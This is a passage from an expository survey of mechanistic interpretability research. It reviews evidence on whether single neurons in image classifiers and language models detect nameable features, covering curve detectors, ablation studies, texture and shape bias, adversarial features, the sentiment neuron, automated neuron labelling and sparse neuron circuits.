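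*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used this test to compare nine networks. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron and nine that activated it least, then judged which of two new photographs would activate it more. The researchers collected more than 130,000 answers about 767 neurons. They picked the neurons at random from the layers they studied, so the results describe typical neurons rather than a few striking examples.

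With photographs as the guide, people were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks. The networks ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1), the oldest design, and the most recent designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, did slightly worse. There were reasons to expect improvement with scale, since fewer neurons should have to respond to several features in a larger network, and networks trained on more data make decisions more like those of people. Optimised images helped less than photographs for every network where the researchers tried them.

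A score of 80% is well above guessing, but this was the easiest version of the task: one new photograph was among the most activating in the dataset and the other among the least. Zimmermann and colleagues report that performance "breaks down dramatically" when the difference in activation is less extreme. People can also succeed by matching colours or textures without being able to say what the images share. The result therefore shows that a typical neuron's strongest responses are fairly predictable, but not that people can name what it detects. The comparison also excludes networks released since 2023.

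Feature visualization can also produce misleading images. Zimmermann and colleagues cite Geirhos and colleagues (2023), who showed that the method is not guaranteed to be reliable. An optimised image looks quite unlike a photograph, so a neuron's response to it may not show how the neuron responds to photographs. It is safer to treat such an image as a guess about the neuron and test that guess on ordinary inputs.

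### The curve detectors

Olah and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to show that single neurons detect something a person can name. They studied about ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1 and gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. They chose curves because they lie between edges, which nearly everyone agrees that networks detect, and objects, which many people doubt that networks detect.

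- Images optimised to activate the neurons contain curves.
- Photographs that activate them strongly contain curves at the expected angle, and those that activate them moderately contain less perfect ones.
- Drawings of curves activate them, while straight lines and sharp corners do not do so strongly.
- If someone rotates a photograph of a curve, the activation of one neuron fades as that of the next one rises.
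- The weights leading into the neurons amount to a sensible method for detecting curves.
- Later neurons that take input from them respond to shapes with curves in them, such as circles and spirals.
- When the researchers set the weights by hand according to this method, the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals.

The list is useful because each argument covers a weakness of another. Optimised images might be unlike anything the neuron normally receives, whereas the photographs are the kind of input it does receive. The neuron could be responding to something that merely accompanies curves in the photographs, but the drawings contain little besides curves.

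The team's longer study measured one of these neurons on ordinary images. One of the researchers labelled more than 800 small image patches by hand, with equal numbers from each range of activation, without seeing the neuron's activations. He sorted them into clear curves, imperfect curves, patches with no curve, and curves facing another way. The strongest activations came almost entirely from curves, and the most negative values, before the ReLU removes them, came almost entirely from curves facing the wrong way.

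Weaker activations are harder to interpret. The neuron activates on about 11% of patches, usually only slightly and very rarely strongly. The labeller saw no curve in many of the patches that activated it weakly. Most of the patches he did label as curves also seemed to activate the neuron weakly or not at all, once the researchers accounted for how common such patches are. They think labelling errors explain at least part of this, so they did not report what share of all curves the neuron detects, a measure close to the one Gale and colleagues consider essential.

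They instead weighted each patch by the size of its activation. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 on each of nine patches and 500 on a tenth. The tenth patch is only 10% of the patches but supplies 500/590, or 85%, of the total activation, so it probably matters most to later layers. By this measure, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the curve neuron's activation.

Whether 55% is high depends on what makes up the rest. The researchers attribute the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. To look for missed curves, they identified which neurons in the previous layer had contributed to the activation and generated an image to match. Many patches with no visible curve turned out to contain a faint one, and the researchers suggest that the neuron is better at finding curves than a person. This argument is partly circular. The previous layer includes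 simpler curve detectors, so an image built from their activity might show a curve even if they had responded to something else.

The drawings don't depend on anyone's labels. The researchers varied the angle and radius of a drawn curve and found that the best drawings activated the neuron up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Colour and brightness made little difference. They also drew shapes that changed gradually from a sharp angle to a smooth arc, and peak activation rose at each step. This is strong evidence that the shape itself causes the response.

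With the same drawings, changes in angle or radius that a person can barely see sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations. The researchers describe the curve detectors as fragile, and they found the same problem in second-layer edge detectors. The neurons also respond to short lines at right angles to the curve, like the marks around a clock face, and nobody knows why. "Curve detector" is therefore a good but inexact description of what the neuron does.

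Names can also change with closer study. A neuron in the next layer at first seemed to detect upward curves, with puzzling responses at two other angles. The photographs that activated it most showed the rims of cups and pans seen at an angle, so the researchers now describe it as a detector of tilted circles. They give this as an example of how the choice of name can be subjective.

They had expected the project to take a week, but it took months. They argue that the basic function of most neurons is clear at a glance and that the rest is detail. That may be true, but the cup neuron is a reason to be cautious about judging a neuron at a glance.

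### Many kinds of image, one neuron

The neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs sits several layers after the curve detectors. A neuron that responds to very different images is not necessarily polysemantic, because the images can share a meaning. Goh and colleagues (2021) reported neurons that respond to varied images with a shared meaning in CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions. Their best-known example responds to Spider-Man. Feucht and Bau explain that a 2005 study of the human brain inspired this work. The study described a cell that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name.

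Feucht finds the comparison with the brain a little odd. CLIP has to connect pictures with words to do its task, so it needs features that ignore visual style, although it is surprising that some of them appear in single neurons. The brain cells are controversial, and one of the scientists behind the original study now doubts that line of work.

Like the neuron for cats and cars, some neurons in other networks seem to mix unrelated things. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes a neuron whose optimised image was a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub, regardless of where the optimisation started. In GoogLeNet, Zhou and colleagues found a neuron that activates on both jets and white ellipsoids. They group it with neurons that generalise over a concept, which is plausible because a jet's body is often white and rounded. It is not always clear whether a neuron has one broad meaning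 or two narrow ones.

Most of the large surveys can't show how common polysemantic neurons are. Network Dissection gives each neuron only its highest-scoring label, even if several concepts pass the threshold. In 2014, Zhou and colleagues had crowd workers name one theme for each neuron, so a neuron with two equally common themes would have failed the 75% test and looked meaningless.

Olah and colleagues hope to understand a network by reading the weights between its features, but neurons with several meanings make this harder. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another neuron with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections, and nobody can tell from the weight alone which of them the network uses. Olah and colleagues suspect that such neurons arise because the network spreads each feature across many neurons to fit in more features, which is called superposition.

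## Do image classifiers depend on nameable features?

A network can contain a neuron that detects beds without depending on it to recognise bedrooms. Later layers might not use the neuron's output, or other neurons might supply the same information. Researchers have tested whether such detectors affect the network's output by removing neurons and by changing what is visible in an image.

### Removing selective neurons

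Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether the neurons that respond mainly to one class are the ones a network needs most. They gave each neuron a selectivity index,

(μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂),

where μ₁ is its average activation on the class that activates it most and μ₂ is its average on all other classes. A neuron that averages 6 on dogs and 2 on everything else scores 4/8, or 0.5. A neuron that responds only to dogs scores 1.

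They then set each neuron's activation to zero in turn and measured how much worse the network did on test images. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing the more selective neurons tended to do less damage. Most of that correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, selective neurons were again no more important than the others.

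Networks that did well on new images depended less on single neurons. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that the best five withstood the removal of neurons better than the worst five. They suggest that highly selective neurons may even harm a network, and that researchers who study such neurons may be misleading themselves.

However, the index measures selectivity for a class, not for a feature. A perfect curve detector would get a low score, because curves appear in images of almost every class. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure feature selectivity and that their result may not extend to it. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019) are less careful in *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*. They also report that "interpretable units" are not critical to generalisation, but they use the term to mean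 units with high class selectivity.

### The damage class by class

An average over all classes can hide a large effect on a few of them. If a network sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, and removing a neuron lowers its accuracy by 50 percentage points on one kind and not at all on the rest, overall accuracy falls by only 50/365, or about 0.14 percentage points.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, therefore measured the loss of accuracy on each class separately. In an AlexNet trained on scenes, removing a neuron that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 points on bedrooms. Removing a waterfall neuron lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. For more than half the neurons in the fifth convolutional layer, removing that neuron alone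 lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

The largest of 365 accuracy drops will look fairly large even if the drops are random, so this result needs a control. Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's axes at random, removed one of the new directions at a time, and rotated the axes back. The largest drops for single classes were smaller than those from removing real neurons. They also confirmed the earlier finding that selective neurons matter less to overall accuracy, but removing a more selective neuron caused a larger drop in the class it affected most.

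They then tested whether what a neuron detects predicts how the network uses it. They trained a simple classifier to predict, from a neuron's overlap scores with about 1,200 labelled concepts, which scene's recognition would suffer most if the neuron were removed. The classifier learned from three copies of AlexNet and was right for 38.7% of the neurons in two other copies, compared with about 0.3% for a random guess. This is good evidence that the named concepts help predict how the network uses a neuron, although most of the predictions were wrong.

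In their 2020 study of VGG-16, Bau and colleagues removed groups of neurons from a layer of 512. The four neurons that mattered most for recognising ski resorts respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing those four lowered the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%. Larger groups had these effects:

| Neurons removed | Ski resorts against other scenes | All 365 classes |
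| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| *Guessing* | *50%* | *0.27%* |

The pattern held for the other scenes, where removing the 20 most important neurons reduced average accuracy to 53.0%. The network clearly relies on a small group of neurons for each scene. The evidence that it relies on nameable neurons is weaker, because Bau and colleagues chose the 20 by how much removing them lowered accuracy, not by what they respond to. Removing twenty neurons that nobody could interpret might have produced the same drop. However, the researchers report that neurons important to many scenes match concepts better than neurons important to one scene or none.

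Another experiment in the same paper avoids this problem, but instead of a classifier it uses a network that generates pictures of churches. The researchers chose the 20 neurons that best matched trees. Removing them cut the number of tree pixels by 53.3% and left buildings and other objects unchanged. When the researchers forced 20 door neurons to activate strongly, the network added doors to buildings, but almost never to trees or the sky.

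### Neurons that cover for each other

*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) warns that redundancy between neurons can make single-neuron ablation misleading. It cites experiments by Amjad and colleagues, who got the same result as Morcos and colleagues when they removed neurons one at a time but found signs that selectivity helps when they removed several together.

Ablating neurons after training also can't show whether a network needed to learn selective neurons, because the other neurons have already adapted to having them. Leavitt and Morcos avoided this problem by penalising class selectivity during training. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) recounts that networks with less selectivity performed better on inputs with naturalistic corruptions. However, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity is important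 for learning in the first few passes through the data, so selective neurons might help a network learn even if it doesn't need them later.

The training method also affects how much a network relies on nameable neurons. Zhou and colleagues trained an AlexNet with dropout, switching off a random half of one layer's neurons at each step. Removing a single neuron from that layer after training reduced accuracy on any one class much less than without dropout. Far fewer of the layer's neurons matched a concept, yet the network's overall accuracy was only 2% lower.

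### Small patches are enough

Even when a network uses a feature, it may not follow the textbook account of recognising objects by assembling parts into a whole. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built classifiers that cannot do this. Their BagNets are versions of ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, that examine an image one small patch at a time, score each patch for every class, and average the scores, ignoring where the patches are. An image of five loose wheels would therefore give a BagNet more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle.

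A BagNet using patches of 33 by 33 pixels, about 2% of the image, had the right class among its top five predictions 87.6% of the time. With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, its top-five accuracy was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's. An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches 92.9%, so most of ImageNet can be classified without information about how the parts of an object fit together.

The task may still depend on nameable features. Many of the patches that most influenced the BagNets show something easy to describe, such as a flamingo's beak or the text on a book jacket. For the tench, a large fish, they often show fingers against a greenish background, because people photograph themselves holding up their catch. Fingers are also a nameable feature, but the example shows that we can't assume a network that recognises tench has a feature for fish.

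BagNets show that a network can classify images from small patches, but ordinary networks may work differently. To compare them, Brendel and Bethge scrambled images with an algorithm that keeps local patterns but destroys the overall layout. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people find such images much harder. The algorithm matches statistics of a network's hidden activations, which may favour VGG-16 over people. VGG-16 also combined little information from parts of the image more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks combined more, so they resemble BagNets less.

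### Elephant skin on a cat

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) compared how much people and networks rely on shape and texture to classify images. They used style transfer, which repaints one image in the style of another, to make 1,280 pictures, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and networks assigned each picture to one of 16 categories. The table excludes the substantial fraction of trials in which the answer matched neither the shape nor the texture.

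| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The preference comes partly from the training data. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class, and trained a new ResNet-50 on the result. It classified images by shape 81% of the time. The repainting evidently removed most of the local clues, because a BagNet with 9-pixel patches, which had reached 70.0% top-five accuracy on ordinary ImageNet, reached only 10.0% when trained and tested on the repainted version.

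GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, is the network with the well-studied curve detectors. If it relies mostly on texture, those detectors might seem to have little effect on how it classifies images.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the design of this experiment. The "texture" in the pictures also carried colour and small pieces of shape. It covered the background as well as the object, so the networks received more of it. People answered by clicking on icons of object outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape. A forced choice also measures which cue a network follows when the two conflict, not how much it depends on each cue in a normal photograph.

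Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time. They cut photographs into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt global shape, or used a 6-by-6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter that preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

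| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

They conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. But the smoothing removed less texture than the shuffling removed shape. The researchers measured both effects on 800 images, with almost the same filter settings, and found that about 52% of the texture remained after smoothing but only 18% of the shape remained after the 6-by-6 shuffle. A stronger filter might have lowered the networks' performance more, though it would also have damaged the shapes.

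Shuffling also adds artificial edges between the pieces. As a control, the researchers drew the edges from an 8-by-8 shuffle over the intact photographs. The basic ResNet-50 kept 54.0% of its accuracy, compared with 6.9% after the full shuffle. Edges alone can account for nearly half of the network's loss, although the drawn lines also interrupt some of the object's contours.

The study makes it hard to argue that convolutional networks are inherently biased towards texture. Modern training more than doubled how much performance the same architecture retained when local shape was removed, which is consistent with the effect of repainted images in the earlier experiment. The training data also mattered, since networks trained on satellite images relied more on texture and those trained on medical images relied more on colour.

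The disagreement is partly about what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture filled with many small bottles as a texture, while Burgert and colleagues would count the contours of each bottle as local shape. Both can be right that a standard network relies heavily on small-scale structure. A curve is local shape in Burgert and colleagues' sense, so GoogLeNet could use its curve detectors even when it picks the "texture" answer. This is only a possibility, because neither experiment tests individual neurons.

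### Patterns that people cannot see

Adversarial examples suggest that networks also use patterns that people cannot see, unlike textures and fingers. These examples are images with changes too small for a person to notice that make a network give the wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these images exploit real regularities in the data, whereas researchers had tended to regard them as a malfunction.

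They define a feature as any function from an image to a number, much as Olah and colleagues do in *Zoom In*. Let the label y be +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. A feature f is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average, and robust if that average stays positive after an adversary makes the worst allowed change to each image. Suppose the average is 0.5 for a feature that scores pointed ears, and the adversary can lower it by at most 0.1. The feature is robust because its average is still at least 0.4. If a faint pixel pattern also averages 0.5 but the adversary can lower it by 0.8, its average becomes −0.3 and it points to the wrong class. Nothing in ordinary training favors the ears, since both features are equally useful on unaltered images.

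To separate the two kinds of feature, the researchers started with a network trained to resist adversarial changes. For each training photograph, they took an unrelated image, adjusted it until the network's last hidden layer responded as it did to the photograph, and gave the new image the photograph's label. The resulting "robust" dataset contains mainly the features the resistant network uses. A new network trained on it in the ordinary way was accurate on normal photographs and also fairly resistant to attack. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with an ordinary network. Training on this "non-robust" dataset gave good accuracy but almost no resistance.

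In one experiment, they changed each photograph in a training set very slightly so that an ordinary network misclassified it, for example as a cat instead of a dog, and then labelled it with the wrong class. They trained a new network on these photographs. Although the training set would look mislabelled to a person, the new network achieved good accuracy on normal photographs with correct labels.

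In one version of the experiment, each class always received the same wrong label. If every dog was labeled "cat", a network that learned from visible dog features would call normal dogs cats. It could classify normal dogs correctly only by using the faint patterns. As *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) observes, networks can learn these patterns even when the visible features suggest a different class.

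Ilyas and colleagues call the patterns features because they help classify photographs the network has never seen. Patterns that occur only by chance in one training set would not help. A tail or an ear is no more natural to a network than any other predictive pattern. The patterns count as features under the definition in *Zoom In*, but not as meaningful ones, at least until someone can put them into words.

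Ilyas and colleagues warn that the constraints used in feature visualization to make optimised images look natural can also hide features that matter to the network. An image optimised for a neuron may show a clear dog's head but leave out a faint pattern that contributes just as much to the neuron's activation.

### Other causes of adversarial examples

If different networks learn the same faint patterns, an attack designed for one should often fool another, as happens in practice. Even *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), a critical re-examination of the theory, grants that it explains this well. But the theory doesn't cover every attack. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind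 spots in one network's weights. A successful attack therefore doesn't by itself show that a network relies on a hidden but predictive pattern.

Superposition could be another cause. If a network stores features as directions that overlap slightly, an attacker could activate the "bed" direction by slightly increasing many unrelated features at once. With 100 features that each overlap with it by 0.05, increasing each by 0.2 would add 1 to the bed activation. In that case, the features could all be nameable, and the attack would exploit their overlap.

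### Absent, or present beside something else?

These experiments support the conclusion that networks can have nameable features and also use predictive patterns that nobody can name. People sometimes take the results to mean that networks have no nameable features. The robust dataset is evidence against that reading, because it shows that a network can learn to classify well mainly from features that survive small changes to the image. Robust features aren't necessarily nameable, but visible properties such as ears are the obvious candidates for them.

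The mislabelled dataset shows that faint patterns are enough for good accuracy, but not how much an ordinary network depends on them when it can also use ears and tails. If it depends on them heavily, a list of all its nameable features could leave out much of what determines its answers.

The same neurons may respond to both kinds of feature. Bau and colleagues changed an image of a ski resort, in ways a person could not see, so that their scene classifier mistook it for a bedroom. The attack lowered the activations of the snow, mountain, house and tree neurons, and raised those of the bed, head and sofa neurons at places where the image contained none of these things. Over 1,000 attacked images, the neurons that changed most were the ones that ablation had identified as important. The network treated the bed neuron's activation as evidence for a bedroom, much as the neuron's name suggests,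 but the neuron was responding to something other than a bed.

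## What do single neurons in language models respond to?

The best-known neuron in a language model seems to track whether a product review is favourable. It attracted attention because nobody had trained the network to recognise opinions, and because one neuron out of thousands seemed to track them by itself.

### The sentiment neuron

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network with a single layer of 4,096 neurons to predict the next character (strictly, the next byte) in 82 million Amazon reviews. The network read one character at a time and updated its activations at each step, so its final activations summarized the whole review.

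They then trained a linear classifier on these summaries to tell positive from negative reviews, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero. The classifier matched some earlier systems after seeing only a dozen labelled examples, which suggested that few of the neurons mattered. One neuron's weight stood out, and a threshold on that neuron alone classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 neurons together. The researchers took this to suggest that the neuron holds almost everything the network retains about sentiment.

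The neuron also affects what the network writes. When the researchers held it at 1 while generating text, the network wrote praise. When they held it at −1, the network wrote mostly complaints, although one of these began by calling the product a great little item. They suggest that this praise appeared because the training data contained over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. The results are evidence that the network uses the neuron to generate text, but the researchers published a handful of samples instead of scoring a large number, and did not report holding other neurons fixed as a control.

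Even if one neuron holds almost all the information, other neurons could hold it too. Donnelly and Roegiest tested this in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (2019) by training classifiers on four sets of reviews, with and without that neuron.

| Neurons given to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
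| All | 91.8% | 87.5% | 91.4% | 92.3% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.9% | 87.0% | 90.7% | 91.8% |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.5% | 84.5% | 88.3% | 91.5% |

Deleting the sentiment neuron made almost no difference. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on random sets of 100 neurons, and most of them did better than the sentiment neuron alone. The single neuron still came close to the sets of 100, but a few other single neurons did about as well as it did.

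However, they removed the neuron only from the classifier's input. The network still had it while reading the review, so the other neurons may have got some of their information from it. The experiment shows that many neurons carry information about sentiment, but not that the network could do without this one, so it doesn't conflict with the effect on generated text.

In another test, Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence from the Stanford set, which lowered the full classifier's accuracy from 91.8% to 52.2%. When the classifier instead used each neuron's average over the whole sentence, accuracy stayed at about 89%. The final activations evidently depend heavily on the last few words. Donnelly and Roegiest did not report this test for the sentiment neuron alone, but Radford and colleagues themselves describe that neuron as a running estimate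 of *local* sentiment, so calling it "the opinion of the review" probably overstates what it represents.

In more recent models, researchers tend to look for sentiment in a direction instead of a neuron. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) describes such a direction in GPT-2 small and several neurons that contribute to it. One seems to activate on "however" when it follows something negative, and another on negative words after a contraction such as "don't". The paper calls these examples anecdotal.

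### One neuron, several meanings

Radford and colleagues found their neuron by looking for sentiment. Researchers who don't know in advance what a neuron detects usually start with the sentences that activate it most. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) shows that this method can be badly misleading.

Researchers ran sentences through BERT and recorded the outputs of the 768 neurons in its final layer that are often used to summarise a sentence. Among questions from the website Quora, those with the highest values on neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the highest-scoring ones began with a date and described a historical event. Among sentences from novels, they described characters taking out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies. Someone who looked at only one of these collections would have been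 confident about what the neuron responds to, but would have missed the other two patterns.

To find out how common this is, the researchers looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Two people judged each set without knowing whether it contained top sentences or random ones.

| Source of the ten sentences | Both people found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top sentences for a neuron | 80% | 8% | 12% |
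| Top sentences for a random direction | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences | 14% | 38% | 48% |

The samples are small, with 25 to 33 sets in each row, but they measure what Szegedy and colleagues had judged by eye in image classifiers. Top sentences share patterns just as often for a random direction as for a neuron. Each neuron's top sentences showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text.

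"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" attributes the illusion mainly to how BERT's activations are arranged. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours and can share a pattern that the direction itself doesn't represent. Each collection of sentences also occupies a separate region, so the same direction can show a different pattern in each collection. Annotators may also have seen some patterns that weren't there, since one reported nearly three times as many patterns per set as another.

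Bolukbasi and colleagues don't rule out meaningful directions in BERT. They sorted the sentences in each collection into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. For 1.9% of neuron-word pairs, it did so in all four collections. If the groups were in random order and the collections were independent, this would happen for about one pair in 13 million.

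The test was also unlikely to show neurons outperforming random directions, because it used values taken after BERT has added together the outputs of many components, and those values have at most a weak privileged basis. The neurons inside each layer's feed-forward block do have a privileged basis, so they are a better place to look. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack (2023)* searched these neurons for more than 100 features in seven models, using probes limited to a few neurons. It reports that early layers represent many features with combinations of neurons, while middle layers seem to have neurons dedicated to broader properties of the text.

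### Labels written by a language model

Reading sentences for every neuron in a large model takes too long. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 do this for the feed-forward neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) describes the first steps. The researchers ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL and, for each neuron, picked the five with its highest activations. They gave GPT-4 these excerpts with the neuron's activation on each token, and GPT-4 wrote a short label for the neuron.

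GPT-4 then used only the label to guess the neuron's activations on other excerpts. The label's score is the correlation between these guesses and the real activations. If the label is "citations" and the neuron activates on the citations in those excerpts and nothing else, the score will be close to 1. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) shows a neuron that behaves roughly this way, activating on a reference to chapter and verse of the Testament of Moses.

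OpenAI's summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models* says that the "vast majority" of the labels GPT-4 wrote for 307,200 neurons scored poorly. Roughly 1,700, or 0.6%, scored at least 0.8. Most of the neurons with these high-scoring labels were not very interesting, and GPT-4 failed to explain many that the researchers did find interesting. Its labels were also worse than those written by people, so a low score can result from a bad label rather than a neuron without a meaning.

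A high score doesn't prove that a label is accurate either. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) used new sentences to test 300 labels that had scored at least 0.8. When a sentence contained something the label covered, the neuron activated 64% of the time, and when the neuron activated, the label covered the cause only 50% of the time. A neuron labelled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia. Labels paired with random neurons did far worse, so GPT-4's labels did capture something about the neurons. But the test counted any activation above zero, and the curve detectors in InceptionV1 would also have looked worse by that standard.

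The scores were so high partly because the scoring used only ten excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about "2001", half of what it covers, but only a random excerpt containing "2001" would reveal this. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains it, five random excerpts will miss it 99.5% of the time.

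Many of the labels are also vague. More than 30% contain the phrase "related to", as in a label about pizza and related food items. It isn't clear whether that label predicts that the neuron will activate on "mozzarella" or "lasagne", so the label is harder to prove wrong.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the labels predict a neuron's effect on the output. Suppose a group of neurons represents years. If GPT-2 XL is given "The year after 2023 is" while those neurons are set to the activations they had for 2000, it should output 2001. On most such tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 labels had no more effect than random neurons. Neurons chosen because their activations correlated with the relevant words did much better, but only in large groups, and the researchers found no task where changing a single neuron produced the predicted answer.

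This is strong evidence that the labels are a poor guide to how the model uses a neuron, but a label could still correctly describe what activates it. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might prepare the model to write a capital letter or help it count sentences, and a label based only on the input doesn't distinguish between these uses.

Later methods produce better labels. For each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Choi and colleagues (2024) generated 20 candidate labels and kept the one that best helped a specially trained model predict the neuron's activations. Labelling has also become cheaper. The research group EleutherAI estimates that labelling 1.5 million features from GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with an open model, compared with roughly $200,000 with earlier methods.

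A method can predict better and still assume that one label per neuron is enough. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) therefore allows several descriptions for the same neuron. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) make the same objection to methods that write a label in one pass, and instead use several language-model agents that work together.

Another way to avoid judging a neuron by the few sentences that activate it most is to start from the model's weights. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) approximates how several attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, jointly affect neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 Small. Using this approximation, the researchers found a neuron that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. The method still needs a sample text for calibration.

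### Small circuits of neurons

The failure to find single neurons with a predictable effect might suggest that neurons are the wrong unit for studying language models. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier comparisons had used the wrong set of neurons. (This is a different Arora from the one who studied word senses.)

A feed-forward block first computes many activations from the incoming vector, applying a nonlinear function to each separately. The down-projection matrix then multiplies each activation by an output vector and adds the results. For example, if three neurons have activations 2, 0 and 1 and output vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the block's output is 2 × (1, 0) + 0 × (0, 1) + 1 × (1, 1) = (3, 1). The activations have a privileged basis, which the output values lack because they are only sums.

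Arora and colleagues compared the two on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Each test pairs two sentence openings, such as "The parents" and "The parent", which should be followed by "are" and "is". Harder versions put other nouns between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". They subtracted the logit of the other verb form from that of the correct one, and estimated how much each neuron contributed to this difference. The neurons with the largest estimates formed the circuit.

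They then tested the circuit on 40 new pairs for each of four sentence types. To see what the circuit can do alone, they set every neuron outside it to its average activation. If m is the average logit difference, then

faithfulness = [m(circuit only) − m(no neurons)] / [m(full model) − m(no neurons)],

where "no neurons" means that all of them are at their averages. Completeness uses the same formula, except that the first term is m with the circuit's neurons at their averages and all the others intact. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0.

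For example, suppose m is 5 for the full model and 1 with no neurons. If the circuit alone gives 4.6, its faithfulness is 3.6/4, or 0.9. If the model without the circuit gives 1.4, completeness is 0.4/4, or 0.1. Completeness checks for the problem that Donnelly and Roegiest found with the sentiment neuron. If other neurons could perform the same function, removing the circuit would barely change m, and completeness would be close to 1.

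Circuits made from the activations before the down-projection were about 100 times smaller than those made from the block's outputs. With the best method of estimating contributions, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 of these neurons, with 14,336 in each of its 32 layers. The 200 may include the same neuron more than once, because the researchers count it separately at each position in the sentence. These neurons are not the whole mechanism, because the attention heads kept working normally.

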